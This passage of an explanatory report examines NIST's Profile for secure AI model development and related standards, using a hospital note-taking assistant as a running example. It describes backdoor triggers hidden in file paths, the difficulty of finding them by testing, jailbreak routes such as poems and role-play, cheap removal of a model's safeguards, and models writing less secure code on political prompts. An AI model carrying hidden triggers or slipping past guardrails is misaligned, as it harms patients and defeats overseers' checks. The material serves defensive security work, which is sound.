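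The Profile covers secure serialisation under PW.6.1, which has low priority and only recommends that developers consider it. That seems too weak, because choosing a safe format takes a producer little effort and rules out a whole class of attack, which few other measures in the Profile can do. A firm that needs a model available only as a pickle file can open it on an isolated computer, convert it to a safe format and discard the original.

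The finished system can also run hostile code if it handles the model's output carelessly. For example, if a referral letter contains a hidden script and the assistant copies the script into a summary, a doctor's web browser might run it when the doctor opens the summary. PW.5.1, a high-priority task, recommends encoding inputs and outputs so that the browser displays scripts as harmless text. It also recommends logging, analysing and validating all inputs and outputs, and cleaning or dropping those with problems. In a hospital the logs would contain medical records, so they would need protection too.

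### What scans and tests can find

PW.7.2 recommends scanning all models for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors and other security issues. Malicious code is far easier to find than a learned backdoor. A scanner can read the steps in a pickle file and flag any that launch a program or open a network connection, because loading weights requires neither. A learned backdoor consists of weights like those in the rest of the model, and no individual weight is suspicious.

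The usual alternative is to run the model and watch what it does. PW.8.1 lists several methods, including penetration testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The Profile also suggests automating testing where possible, so that each new version must pass the tests that earlier versions passed.

Testing every possible trigger is hopeless. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three, the number of possible triggers is

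100,000³ = 1,000,000,000,000,000

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, trying every possible three-token trigger at a million tests a second would take about 32 years. Trying every four-token trigger would take about 3.2 million years. The tester would also need to recognise the bad behaviour, which might appear only during a certain kind of task.

Testers can do better by guessing which trigger an attacker would choose. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a company's name in a file path was enough to activate a backdoor. The hospital could therefore test the assistant in an isolated copy of its system that keeps the hospital's real name, folder structure and software. The laboratory can't easily run this test because it doesn't know who will use the model.

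Each test needs repeating, since a model may respond differently to the same input. If a trigger works with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run has a 5% chance of exposing the backdoor, 32 runs have an 81% chance of exposing it at least once, and 90 runs have a 99% chance. If 300 runs reveal nothing, the tester can be about 95% confident that the chance per run is below 1%. But that result applies only to the trigger and task tested, and the model may still respond to another phrase.

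Some methods look for backdoors in a model's internal calculations, but they require access to its weights. The firm in the example has access because the laboratory published the weights, whereas a customer of a closed model would have to depend on its developer.

No method can rule out a backdoor, so it makes sense to limit the harm one could do. The Profile suggests checking that a model doesn't make significant security decisions without a human involved (PW.1.1). The same idea could apply to medical decisions. An assistant that drafts notes for a doctor to approve is less dangerous than one that can change prescriptions, even if both run on the same model.

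### What NIST's proof establishes

Testing also has limits against attackers who write clever prompts instead of tampering with the training data. Developers try to block forbidden requests with guardrails such as filters, rules and classifiers. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt.

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who also co-wrote the Profile, gave the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). It adapts a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The final version appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

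The argument starts with a policy that classifies some prompts as unacceptable. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem is that, for any such checker, there is a true statement T about the unacceptable prompts for which

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, the checker can never confirm that statement, whatever proof someone offers. The proof has four steps:

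1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If there were a longest one, adding a harmless opening sentence would produce a longer one.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
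3. Now write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program needs only the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits. A value of one million, for example, needs only 20 bits. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n would have produced something that only longer programs can produce. This is a contradiction, so the checker never confirms the statement for any prompt.

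This version assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. Real models accept only a limited amount of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though far too large to test them all. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case, but it is less convincing because one branch of its proof relies on a false statement, which a checker is right not to confirm.

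The theorem is also narrower than NIST's summary of it. The statement the checker can't confirm is about how long a program has to be to produce a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. A system that refused every prompt would be completely robust but useless. The conclusion that attackers can always get through also depends on the assumption that a useful system must accept some prompts whose purpose its rules can't determine.

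That assumption is plausible, and Vassilev supports it with examples. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a drawing made of text characters. Vassilev cites tests by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This evidence is stronger support for NIST's practical advice than the theorem is.

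The advice is to treat security as work that continues after release. NIST describes three continuing activities: red teams search for new attacks before attackers find them, developers update the guardrails against each discovery, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The proof doesn't help attackers much, since it contains no method for constructing a successful prompt.

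In the example, the firm could update its guardrails every week without retraining the model. It would also need to test each update on ordinary clinical notes, because a filter that blocks questions about overdoses might also block a doctor who is treating one.

Vassilev's theorems apply to prompts and do not address whether a tester can find a backdoor in a model's weights. Finding a backdoor is difficult because there are so many possible triggers.

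### What can the buyer of a Chinese model verify?

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) examined how three companies in roughly the same position as the software firm used Chinese open-weight models. The companies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The inquiry covered the models' origin, data and training, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees' two Republican chairmen published the findings on 20 November and called for an American alternative. Part of their evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders can't assess.

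A model's origin can be hard to establish, as the case of Cursor shows. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its model Composer 2 on one from China's Moonshot AI. The report found that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere later acknowledged it, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. A customer who had asked only whether Cursor was an American product would have correctly been told yes, without learning that its model was built on a Chinese one.

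According to Cisco research reported in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026), a label giving a model's country of origin can obscure which earlier models the model depends on and what behaviour it inherited from them. Buyers should therefore ask for the whole chain of models, with a version and hash for each.

Buyers can also check for themselves where a model's software sends data. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that such hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Only the software around the weights can open a network connection, and the buyer can inspect that software and block its outgoing traffic. An agent needs closer supervision because its developers may have given it tools that send messages or browse the web.

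If the developer publishes hashes or signatures, the buyer can also use them to compare the files with the developer's own release, since other people can alter an open model and upload it again. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how safeguards on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu were weakened for an estimated $4,400, which cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A buyer who downloaded such a copy by mistake would have a model that behaves very differently from the original despite having the same name.

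Verifying how a model behaves in unusual circumstances is much harder. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A buyer who tested only ordinary programming tasks would probably miss this. The behaviour could have been planted or could be a side effect of training a model to avoid those topics, but the immediate danger to a company that runs the insecure code is the same.

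These technical limits also apply to models developed outside China. The buyer of an American open-weight model can't rule out a backdoor either, and usually can't see the training data. The developer's country may affect how likely deliberate tampering is and whether a court could make the developer answer questions, but it doesn't make a backdoor easier to find.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials. The Trump administration was also considering whether to make companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026). Such measures could have revealed the origin of Composer 2 earlier, but they would do little to show whether a correctly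 labelled model is safe.

### Finding and reporting faults

The Profile's last group of tasks deals with flaws that appear after release. RV.1.1, a high-priority task, covers collecting reports from acquirers, users and public sources. The Profile recommends telling organisations that use a model how to report problems, and monitoring public databases for flaws in the libraries used to build it. RV.1.2 adds frequent automated scans and tests, with periodic audits. Under RV.1.3, an organisation's policy on disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities should cover models as well as code.

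Suppose a nurse notices that the assistant leaves out drug allergies whenever a note contains a certain phrase. The hospital reports this to the firm, which must find the cause. If the firm has kept a copy of the laboratory's original model, it can run the same notes through both versions. If only the fine-tuned version omits the allergies, the firm should look at its own data and training. If both do, the firm should tell the laboratory, which may need to warn everyone else who uses the model.

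The firm should also check its other products built on the same model, in line with RV.3.3, which covers searching for similar vulnerabilities. Its bills of materials would show which products those are.

### Why repair can be expensive

A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. Nobody knows which of a model's billions of weights to change to remove a particular behaviour without affecting others. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations consider the time and cost of rebuilding a model when they plan their response to a flaw (RV.2.2). There are usually several options:

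| Response | When it can work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs or outputs | The trigger or bad output is known | Variants may get through |
| Return to an earlier version | The earlier version lacks the flaw | Later improvements are lost |
| Fine-tune the model again | The bad behaviour is narrow and testable | The flaw may be suppressed but still present |
| Retrain the model | The developer can identify and remove the cause | High cost and long delay |
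| Switch to another model | A suitable replacement exists | The new model needs its own checks |

Returning to an earlier version doesn't help if the poison was in the pretraining data, because every version fine-tuned from the pretrained model may have the same backdoor. If the developer can't find the poisoned documents, retraining on the same data may recreate the backdoor. For a leading model, the developer could spend tens of millions of dollars on retraining without removing it.

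The firm in the example probably can't retrain the laboratory's model. Developers who publish weights often keep the training data private, and few software firms could afford the computing power. The firm would have to add a filter, fine-tune the model or replace it.

RV.2.2, the other high-priority task in this group, includes setting criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to a previous version. The hospital and the firm might agree to switch the assistant off if it omits an allergy from more than one in 1,000 audited notes, or if the laboratory withdraws the underlying model. Agreeing in advance is useful because staff who depend on a product have a reason to keep it running while they argue about how serious a fault is.

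Booth and colleagues also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and to continue work by other means. DoorDash told the House committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on a significant scale and could have moved most uses to other models almost immediately. But replacing one model embedded in a larger system could have taken up to six months. Until such a replacement is ready, a company needs another fallback, such as having staff do the work by hand.

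With open weights, the firm has its own copy of the model, so the laboratory can't change or withdraw it without warning, and the firm can keep an old version indefinitely. But the laboratory may not know that the firm exists, so the firm has to watch for security notices itself. Its contract with the hospital should specify how quickly the firm must pass them on.

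## How do the practices fit with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is NIST's guide to managing every kind of risk from AI, including security risks. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, eighteen months before the Profile, under a law that Congress passed in 2020. Like the Profile, it is voluntary. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a trustworthy AI system is secure and resilient, as well as reliable, safe, accountable, explainable, protective of privacy and fair.

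Even without an attacker, the hospital's note-taking assistant might invent a symptom or write worse summaries for patients with strong accents. The AI RMF covers both problems, along with attacks. The Profile covers only cybersecurity during development, so it would help the hospital's suppliers keep a backdoor out of the model but would do little about invented symptoms.

### Functions and subcategories

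The AI RMF has four functions:

- Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and habits that an organisation needs for managing AI risk.
- Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure covers testing and tracking those risks.
- Manage covers deciding which risks to deal with first, and then dealing with them.

The framework's Govern function applies to all of an organisation's AI risk management, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to one system at a particular stage of its lifecycle.

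Each function has numbered categories and subcategories. A subcategory describes an outcome but doesn't prescribe a method. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organisation has evaluated and documented its system's security and resilience. This outcome is much broader than a typical task in the Profile, and Booth and colleagues link 14 tasks to it.

### What the cross-references cover

The last column of the Profile's table links its tasks to the AI RMF. PW.3.1, the task of checking training data for poisoning and tampering, refers to three subcategories. Measure 2.1 covers documenting the test data, metrics and tools used in an evaluation, Manage 1.2 covers ranking risks for treatment, and Manage 1.3 covers planning responses to the most important ones. None mentions poisoning. They help an organisation decide how much effort a poisoning check deserves and what to document afterwards, but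 they don't explain how to do the check.

A count of the whole table shows where the two documents overlap:

| Group | Tasks | Refer to any AI RMF subcategory | Refer to Measure 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Protect Software (PS) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 48 | 31 | 14 |

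The overlap is greatest for management work. The three tasks on roles, training and leadership commitment (PO.2.1 to PO.2.3) match Govern 2.1 to 2.3 one for one, and every task on responding to vulnerabilities has at least one reference to the framework. The six PS tasks, which cover stored data, model weights and the integrity of releases, have no such references.

Of the Profile's 21 high-priority tasks, six have no reference to the AI RMF. Three cover protecting code, data and weights (PS.1.1 to PS.1.3). The other three cover separating development environments (PO.5.1), verifying acquired models and components (PW.4.4) and choosing security tests (PW.8.1).

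### What following the AI RMF shows about security

Suppose the software firm tells the hospital it follows the AI RMF. If the claim is true, the firm has probably made someone responsible for AI risks, considered what could go wrong and planned how to respond. The hospital still can't tell who can copy the weights or change the training data. Following the Profile's cross-references from the firm's AI RMF work wouldn't lead it to the tasks that address those questions.

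The firm could reply that Measure 2.7 covers security in general, and that a proper evaluation would include theft and tampering. This is a fair reading. A missing cross-reference shows only that NIST did not list a connection, and doesn't put the subject outside the AI RMF. The PS tasks do reference the OWASP list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, and five of the six tasks cite its entry on model theft.

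Measure 2.7 is broad enough for two firms to satisfy it with very different work. One might hire a red team to attack its chatbot with hostile prompts and write up the results. Another might also test whether an employee could copy the weights to a personal drive. Both would have evaluated and documented security. The Profile's references to Measure 2.7 are closer to the first kind of work, since they come from tasks on criteria, design review, scanning, testing, default settings and fixing flaws.

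A customer should therefore treat a claim to follow the AI RMF as evidence about how a company makes decisions, and ask separately about PS.1.1 to PS.1.3. Conversely, a laboratory could carry out all 48 tasks in the Profile and still sell an assistant that invents symptoms.

The two documents overlap most on bias. PW.3.1 includes looking for bias as well as poisoning, so the firm could examine its medical dataset once for both, provided the reviewers know to look for missing groups of patients as well as suspicious examples.

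### Has NIST revised the AI RMF?

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. In August 2026, NIST still described a revised version as "in progress", and version 1.0 remained current.

Those three topics have little to do with model weights or poisoned data, so the revision could leave the wording of the security subcategories unchanged. Renumbering them would cause more trouble, because the Profile identifies subcategories only by function and number. If Measure 2.7 became Measure 2.6, 14 rows of the Profile would refer to the wrong subcategory until NIST corrected them.

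NIST has continued to build on version 1.0 of the framework. On 7 April 2026, it released a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The profile would suggest risk management practices to operators of services such as power and water.

### Where the other NIST documents belong

Several other NIST documents cover neighbouring ground, and their names are easy to confuse. "Profile" can mean an adaptation of the SSDF, the AI RMF or the Cybersecurity Framework. "RMF" without "AI" usually refers to an older process for managing security and privacy risks in any information system (SP 800-37). The main documents had the following status in late 2026:

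| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Manage all kinds of AI risk | Final, under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Apply the AI RMF to generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Limit harmful uses of dual-use models | Draft |
| The Profile (SP 800-218A) | Develop models securely | Final, July 2024 |
| Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 | Manage an organisation's cybersecurity as a whole | Final, 2024 |
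| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Apply the CSF to AI | Preliminary draft |
| SP 800-53 | Catalogue of specific security controls | Final |
| Control overlays for AI (IR 8605 series) | Select and adapt SP 800-53 controls for AI | Outline of one overlay |

NIST AI 600-1, published on the same day as the Profile, identifies risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them. The Profile lists it among the resources for risks other than cybersecurity, so a producer of generative models could reasonably use both.

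AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is meant to protect people from users who would cause harm with a model, whereas the Profile mainly protects the model itself from attackers. Both concerns apply when someone steals the weights in order to misuse the model. NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still called AI 800-1 a draft.

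On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for public comment on a newer draft of its own, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is probably closer to AI 800-1 than to the Profile. "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

#### The Cybersecurity Framework and its AI profile

The CSF covers cybersecurity across an organisation, including payroll records and email. Like the AI RMF, it is divided into functions, categories and subcategories, and it has a function called Govern. "Govern 2.1" in the Profile's table refers to the AI RMF.

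*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the CSF to AI. Its three focus areas are protecting the components of AI systems ("Secure"), using AI to defend against attacks ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). Only "Secure" overlaps much with the Profile. A hospital that used no AI would still have a reason to read "Thwart", since criminals could use AI to write convincing emails to its staff.

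The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST held three online working sessions about it in April and May 2026. NIST had planned to release a fuller draft during 2026, but in November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page's title uses "SI" because the government switched to that term from "AI", but the draft keeps its old name.

#### Control overlays

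SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls, is the most detailed of these documents. An overlay selects controls from it for a particular kind of system, adds guidance and sometimes fills in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for flaws. NIST proposed five AI overlays in August 2025, one each for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

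The work has fallen behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, and moved the target for a full draft to between April and June. It planned then to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October, the project page still had only the outline.

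The overlay for AI developers is the most relevant to the Profile. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it could map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in the Profile and AI 800-1. Until it exists, developers who want to map a Profile task to a specific control have to do it themselves.

### One poisoning check at every level

The software firm's fine-tuning data can show how the documents could work together. Suppose a contractor delivers 5,000 examples of medical consultations with model summaries, and the firm wants to check them for poisoning before training.

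The firm first has to decide how thorough to be, which is the kind of decision that Manage 1.2 covers. At a minute per example, reading everything would take

5,000 / 60 ≈ 83 hours

or about two working weeks for one person. Reading a random sample of 300 would take only five hours. Each poisoned example has a 6% chance of being in that sample (300 / 5,000), so if 50 examples are poisoned, the chance that the reader sees at least one is

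1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95%

With only five poisoned examples, the chance falls to

1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 27%

and in both cases the reader also has to recognise the poison. The summaries will end up in medical records, so the firm decides that a small attack would be serious enough to justify reading everything. Under Manage 1.3, it also decides in advance to reject the whole delivery if it confirms a single poisoned example.

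The Profile lists tasks for carrying out this decision. The firm records where the data came from, including the source of any examples the contractor got from someone else (PW.3.2), checks the data (PW.3.1), and protects it until training starts (PS.1.2).

Specific controls come from SP 800-53. The closest official guide is the outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January, although its two use cases are predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. Several of its controls suit the firm's data too:

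| Level | What the firm does | Evidence it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF: Manage 1.2 and 1.3, Measure 2.1 | Ranks the risk, chooses a full reading and sets the rule for rejection | Dated decision with a named owner, list of tests and tools |
| Profile: PW.3.1, PW.3.2 | Checks the data's origin, integrity and contents | Source record, reviewers' findings on each batch |
| SP 800-53: provenance (SR-04), integrity (SI-07), trusted sources and formats (SI-10(05)) | Accepts only files in the agreed format that match the contractor's signed manifest | Manifest, result of the comparison |
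| SP 800-53: quality metrics (SA-15(01)) | Blocks training until the data passes | Pass or fail result |
| SP 800-53: event logging (AU-02), automated monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Records and watches access to the data after the check | Access log, alerts |

The outline explains only two of these controls in any detail. Under SA-15(01), an organisation can set acceptable levels of trust and reliability for its training data, and shouldn't deploy a model that doesn't meet them. Under SI-04(02), automated tools track what happens to datasets and look for poisoning attempts. The outline only names the other four as candidates, so the table shows only one possible way to apply them to fine-tuning data.

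Six months later, a nurse reports that the assistant omits drug allergies whenever a note contains a certain phrase. The firm can search the training examples for the phrase, use the manifest to confirm that it is searching the right files, and look up who reviewed them. With only the evidence in the first row, it could show that it had taken poisoning seriously, but not which examples it had trained the model on.

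Some evidence can also be used for several documents. The manifest, for instance, supports PW.3.1, PS.1.2 and SI-07, so a firm that organises its records by dataset can cite the same file in each document instead of producing separate reports.

### Do the documents overlap too much?

A small developer could reasonably wonder where to start with these documents. The Profile and the outline for predictive AI both contain advice on checking training data, and the AI RMF and CSF contain broader advice on risk. Each document uses different wording and numbering.

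The draft Cyber AI Profile used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever AI didn't change the usual advice. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), some commenters thought readers could mistake this for extra expectations that paralleled or even conflicted with existing rules. Participants in the project also felt strongly that NIST should build on existing practices rather than create something new for AI.

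The burden may be heaviest for small firms, although the essay doesn't discuss them separately. The outline for predictive AI assumes an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented SP 800-53's baseline for moderate-impact systems, a long list of controls for systems whose failure would do serious harm. A six-person start-up is unlikely to have done this. NIST said it would revisit the assumption and asked reviewers to suggest alternatives.

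NIST says organisations can combine the documents and take what they need. The overlays are voluntary, and organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to them. The Profile's cross-references are meant to help people who already use another document, and NIST invites other standards bodies to submit their own mappings.

This answer works well for a company that already has security staff. If the company encrypts its stored files, for example, it can encrypt model weights the same way, and NIST uses this case to show where AI changes nothing important. The preferred new wording for such entries, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", would make it clearer that the company has nothing extra to do.

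The answer is weaker for a small developer, because deciding that an item doesn't apply takes the expertise to understand it. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that carrying out the practices may require experts in secure software or AI development, and a small firm may have neither.

Priority levels could help such a firm, but NIST would prefer to remove them from the Cyber AI Profile. It argues that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that rankings go out of date quickly as AI changes, and that an organisation using two profiles may find that their rankings conflict. These are good reasons not to impose one ranking on everyone, but a small team would lose its only official hint about what to do first. NIST could meet both concerns by publishing a few short example rankings, such as one for a ten-person firm that fine-tunes open models.

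Cross-references also need updating. The Profile refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's attack catalogue, while the outline for predictive AI uses attack numbers from the 2025 edition. NIST has since released a draft of the next edition. A developer following a reference between documents may therefore have to check which edition it refers to.

The overlay for AI developers could considerably reduce this work because a small firm could start from the Profile's tasks and look up the matching controls. In January 2026, NIST described the mapping as "resources pending".

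## What do other voluntary standards ask for?

The software firm in the earlier example may have customers who have never heard of the Profile. A British hospital might ask whether the firm follows the UK government's code on AI security, and an international hospital group might want a certificate for AI management. The code and the standard behind the certificate cover many of the same topics as the Profile, but the documents differ in how firmly they word their requirements and in whether an outsider can check that a firm meets them.

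### From joint guidelines to a European standard

On 26 November 2023, eight months before the Profile came out, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. According to CISA (2023), 23 cybersecurity organisations from the United States and other countries signed the guidelines. The law firm Reed Smith notes that they have four phases: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They therefore extend further into a system's use than the Profile does.

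The guidelines in Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) are for providers of any system that uses AI. The NCSC intended them mainly for providers who use models hosted by an organisation, which describes the software firm well. They contain no "shall" provisions and mostly describe what a careful provider does. Such a provider documents the sources of its training data, protects the model against copying and against extraction through queries, and shares hashes or signatures for model files and datasets after training.

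SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated general security advice. The repetition is partly deliberate, since the guidelines align closely with NIST's SSDF, as Piracy Monitor's *UK, US and other cybersecurity agencies publish Guidelines* points out. General advice is still useful to AI developers, because RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws.

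The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, builds on the guidelines and is more specific. It has 13 principles, each with numbered provisions that use either "shall" or "should". When the government consulted on the plan in 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed it, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

The Code defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". Nobody has to follow the Code, but a company that ignores a "shall" provision can't truthfully claim to follow the Code in full. The Profile has no equivalent, since it lets organisations omit items.

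The government always meant the Code to become an international standard, and submitted it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a non-profit body with over 900 member organisations. ETSI first issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 72 provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. On 8 December 2025, it adopted a full European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*.

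National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline did not apply to companies, which remain free to ignore the standard. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation.

The UK government promised to update its Code to mirror the ETSI standard. As of May 2026, the Code's landing page (UK government, 2025) showed no update. This makes little difference for training data and weights, because the main provisions on them are worded the same in both documents.

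### What the ETSI standard adds to the Profile

For most of its principles, EN 304 223 specifies who is primarily responsible, whereas the Profile leaves this to the parties. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy one, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. In the hospital example, the laboratory is a developer, and so is the firm, because it fine-tunes the model. The firm is probably also a system operator, since that role includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract. The hospital is a system operator if the assistant runs on the hospital's own computers.

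These roles can overlap. System operators have to test a system before deployment, and both the firm and the hospital could count as operators. They would still need to agree on who does the testing, but neither could easily argue that testing was only the laboratory's job.

Organisations that sell models without developing or deploying them are "not likely to be in scope" of the UK Code, and the government refers them to its codes on software and governance. A company that only resells other people's models might therefore fall outside the Code, even though a buyer could receive an altered copy from it.

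Some of ETSI's requirements are firmer than the Profile's. Developers and system operators have to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use, so the firm couldn't rely on the laboratory's published test results alone. A system operator that chooses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the documentation with users. The standard also covers maintenance and the disposal of data and models.

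The requirement for weights is much less detailed. If the weights could be confidential, the developer must put "proportionate protections" in place. The standard also requires access controls and separate development environments, but it doesn't mention encryption of weights, approval by two people or air gaps, all of which the Profile lists as examples. Although the standard's wording is firmer than the Profile's, it gives the developer less guidance on how to protect weights. A laboratory that kept valuable weights on an ordinary company server could argue that its protection was proportionate.

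ETSI also requires developers to publish hashes for any model components they give to others. The Profile recommends hashes or signatures. An intruder can often replace a hash along with the model, so a firm that wants real assurance should ask for a signature even from a laboratory that meets the ETSI requirement.

### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), has the same text.

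ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and processes that an organisation uses to pursue its objectives for AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses products with AI, so both the hospital and its suppliers could adopt it. An annex lists 38 controls. Five concern data, and none of the 38 mentions model weights. Data poisoning and model stealing appear only as examples of threats in the guidance on implementing the controls.

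ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the Profile's subject because it deals with security threats specific to AI systems. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC (2026), gives a publication date of 14 October 2026. The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to an independent summary, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, describing how the attack works, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex links the attacks to stages of the life cycle and to the assets they threaten.

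The same summary criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. This would be a serious omission for model weights, since RAND puts insiders in the same class of attacker as crime syndicates. A laboratory that relied on ISO/IEC 27090 alone might prepare well for outside hackers but overlook an engineer who copies the files to a personal drive.

### Industry guidance

OWASP, the volunteer body whose list of risks the Profile cites, also runs the AI Exchange, a free online guide to threats and controls. ETSI refers to the guide under each of the first nine principles of EN 304 223. These references are only for background, so a company can conform to the standard without reading the guide.

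The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group formed in 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS Open. One of its main subjects is the AI supply chain, including the provenance of models and their components. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance for developers of the most advanced models. Its members know the practical obstacles to protecting such models better than most standards committees, but they also have a reason to avoid recommending measures that would be expensive for them. Neither group certifies companies against its guidance.

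### The documents compared

| Document | Addressed to | Wording | Training data | Weights | Covers deployment | Outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Profile (July 2024) | Model producers, system producers, acquirers | "Should" | Record origin, check for poisoning, protect | Restrict access, isolate, monitor, add protection in proportion to risk | Mostly not | No |
| International guidelines (November 2023) | Providers of AI systems | Describes good practice | Document sources, share hashes or signatures | Protect against copying and extraction, share hashes or signatures | Yes | No |
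| UK Code (January 2025) | Mainly developers, system operators, data custodians | "Shall" and "should" | Document public sources, check and protect data | Proportionate protection if confidential, hashes for shared components | Yes | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (December 2025) | Same as UK Code | "Shall" and "should" | Same as UK Code | Same as UK Code | Yes | Assessment method still in development in January 2026 |
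| ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | "Shall", with guidance that uses "should" | Processes for acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | No specific control | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (October 2026) | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Guidance | Detect and mitigate poisoning | Detect and mitigate theft | Yes | No |
| OWASP, Coalition for Secure AI, Frontier Model Forum | Developers and security staff; the Forum addresses frontier developers | Advice | Varies by publication | Varies by publication | Varies by publication | No |

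The assessment method for EN 304 223 is TS 104 216. The status in the table comes from *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK.

### How strong is the requirement to record provenance?

The Profile, EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 42001 all cover the provenance of training data, but a developer could satisfy each with quite different records. Suppose a researcher reports that a website served poisoned text to crawlers during one week in March. A laboratory that trains on web text needs to know whether it downloaded anything from that site that week.

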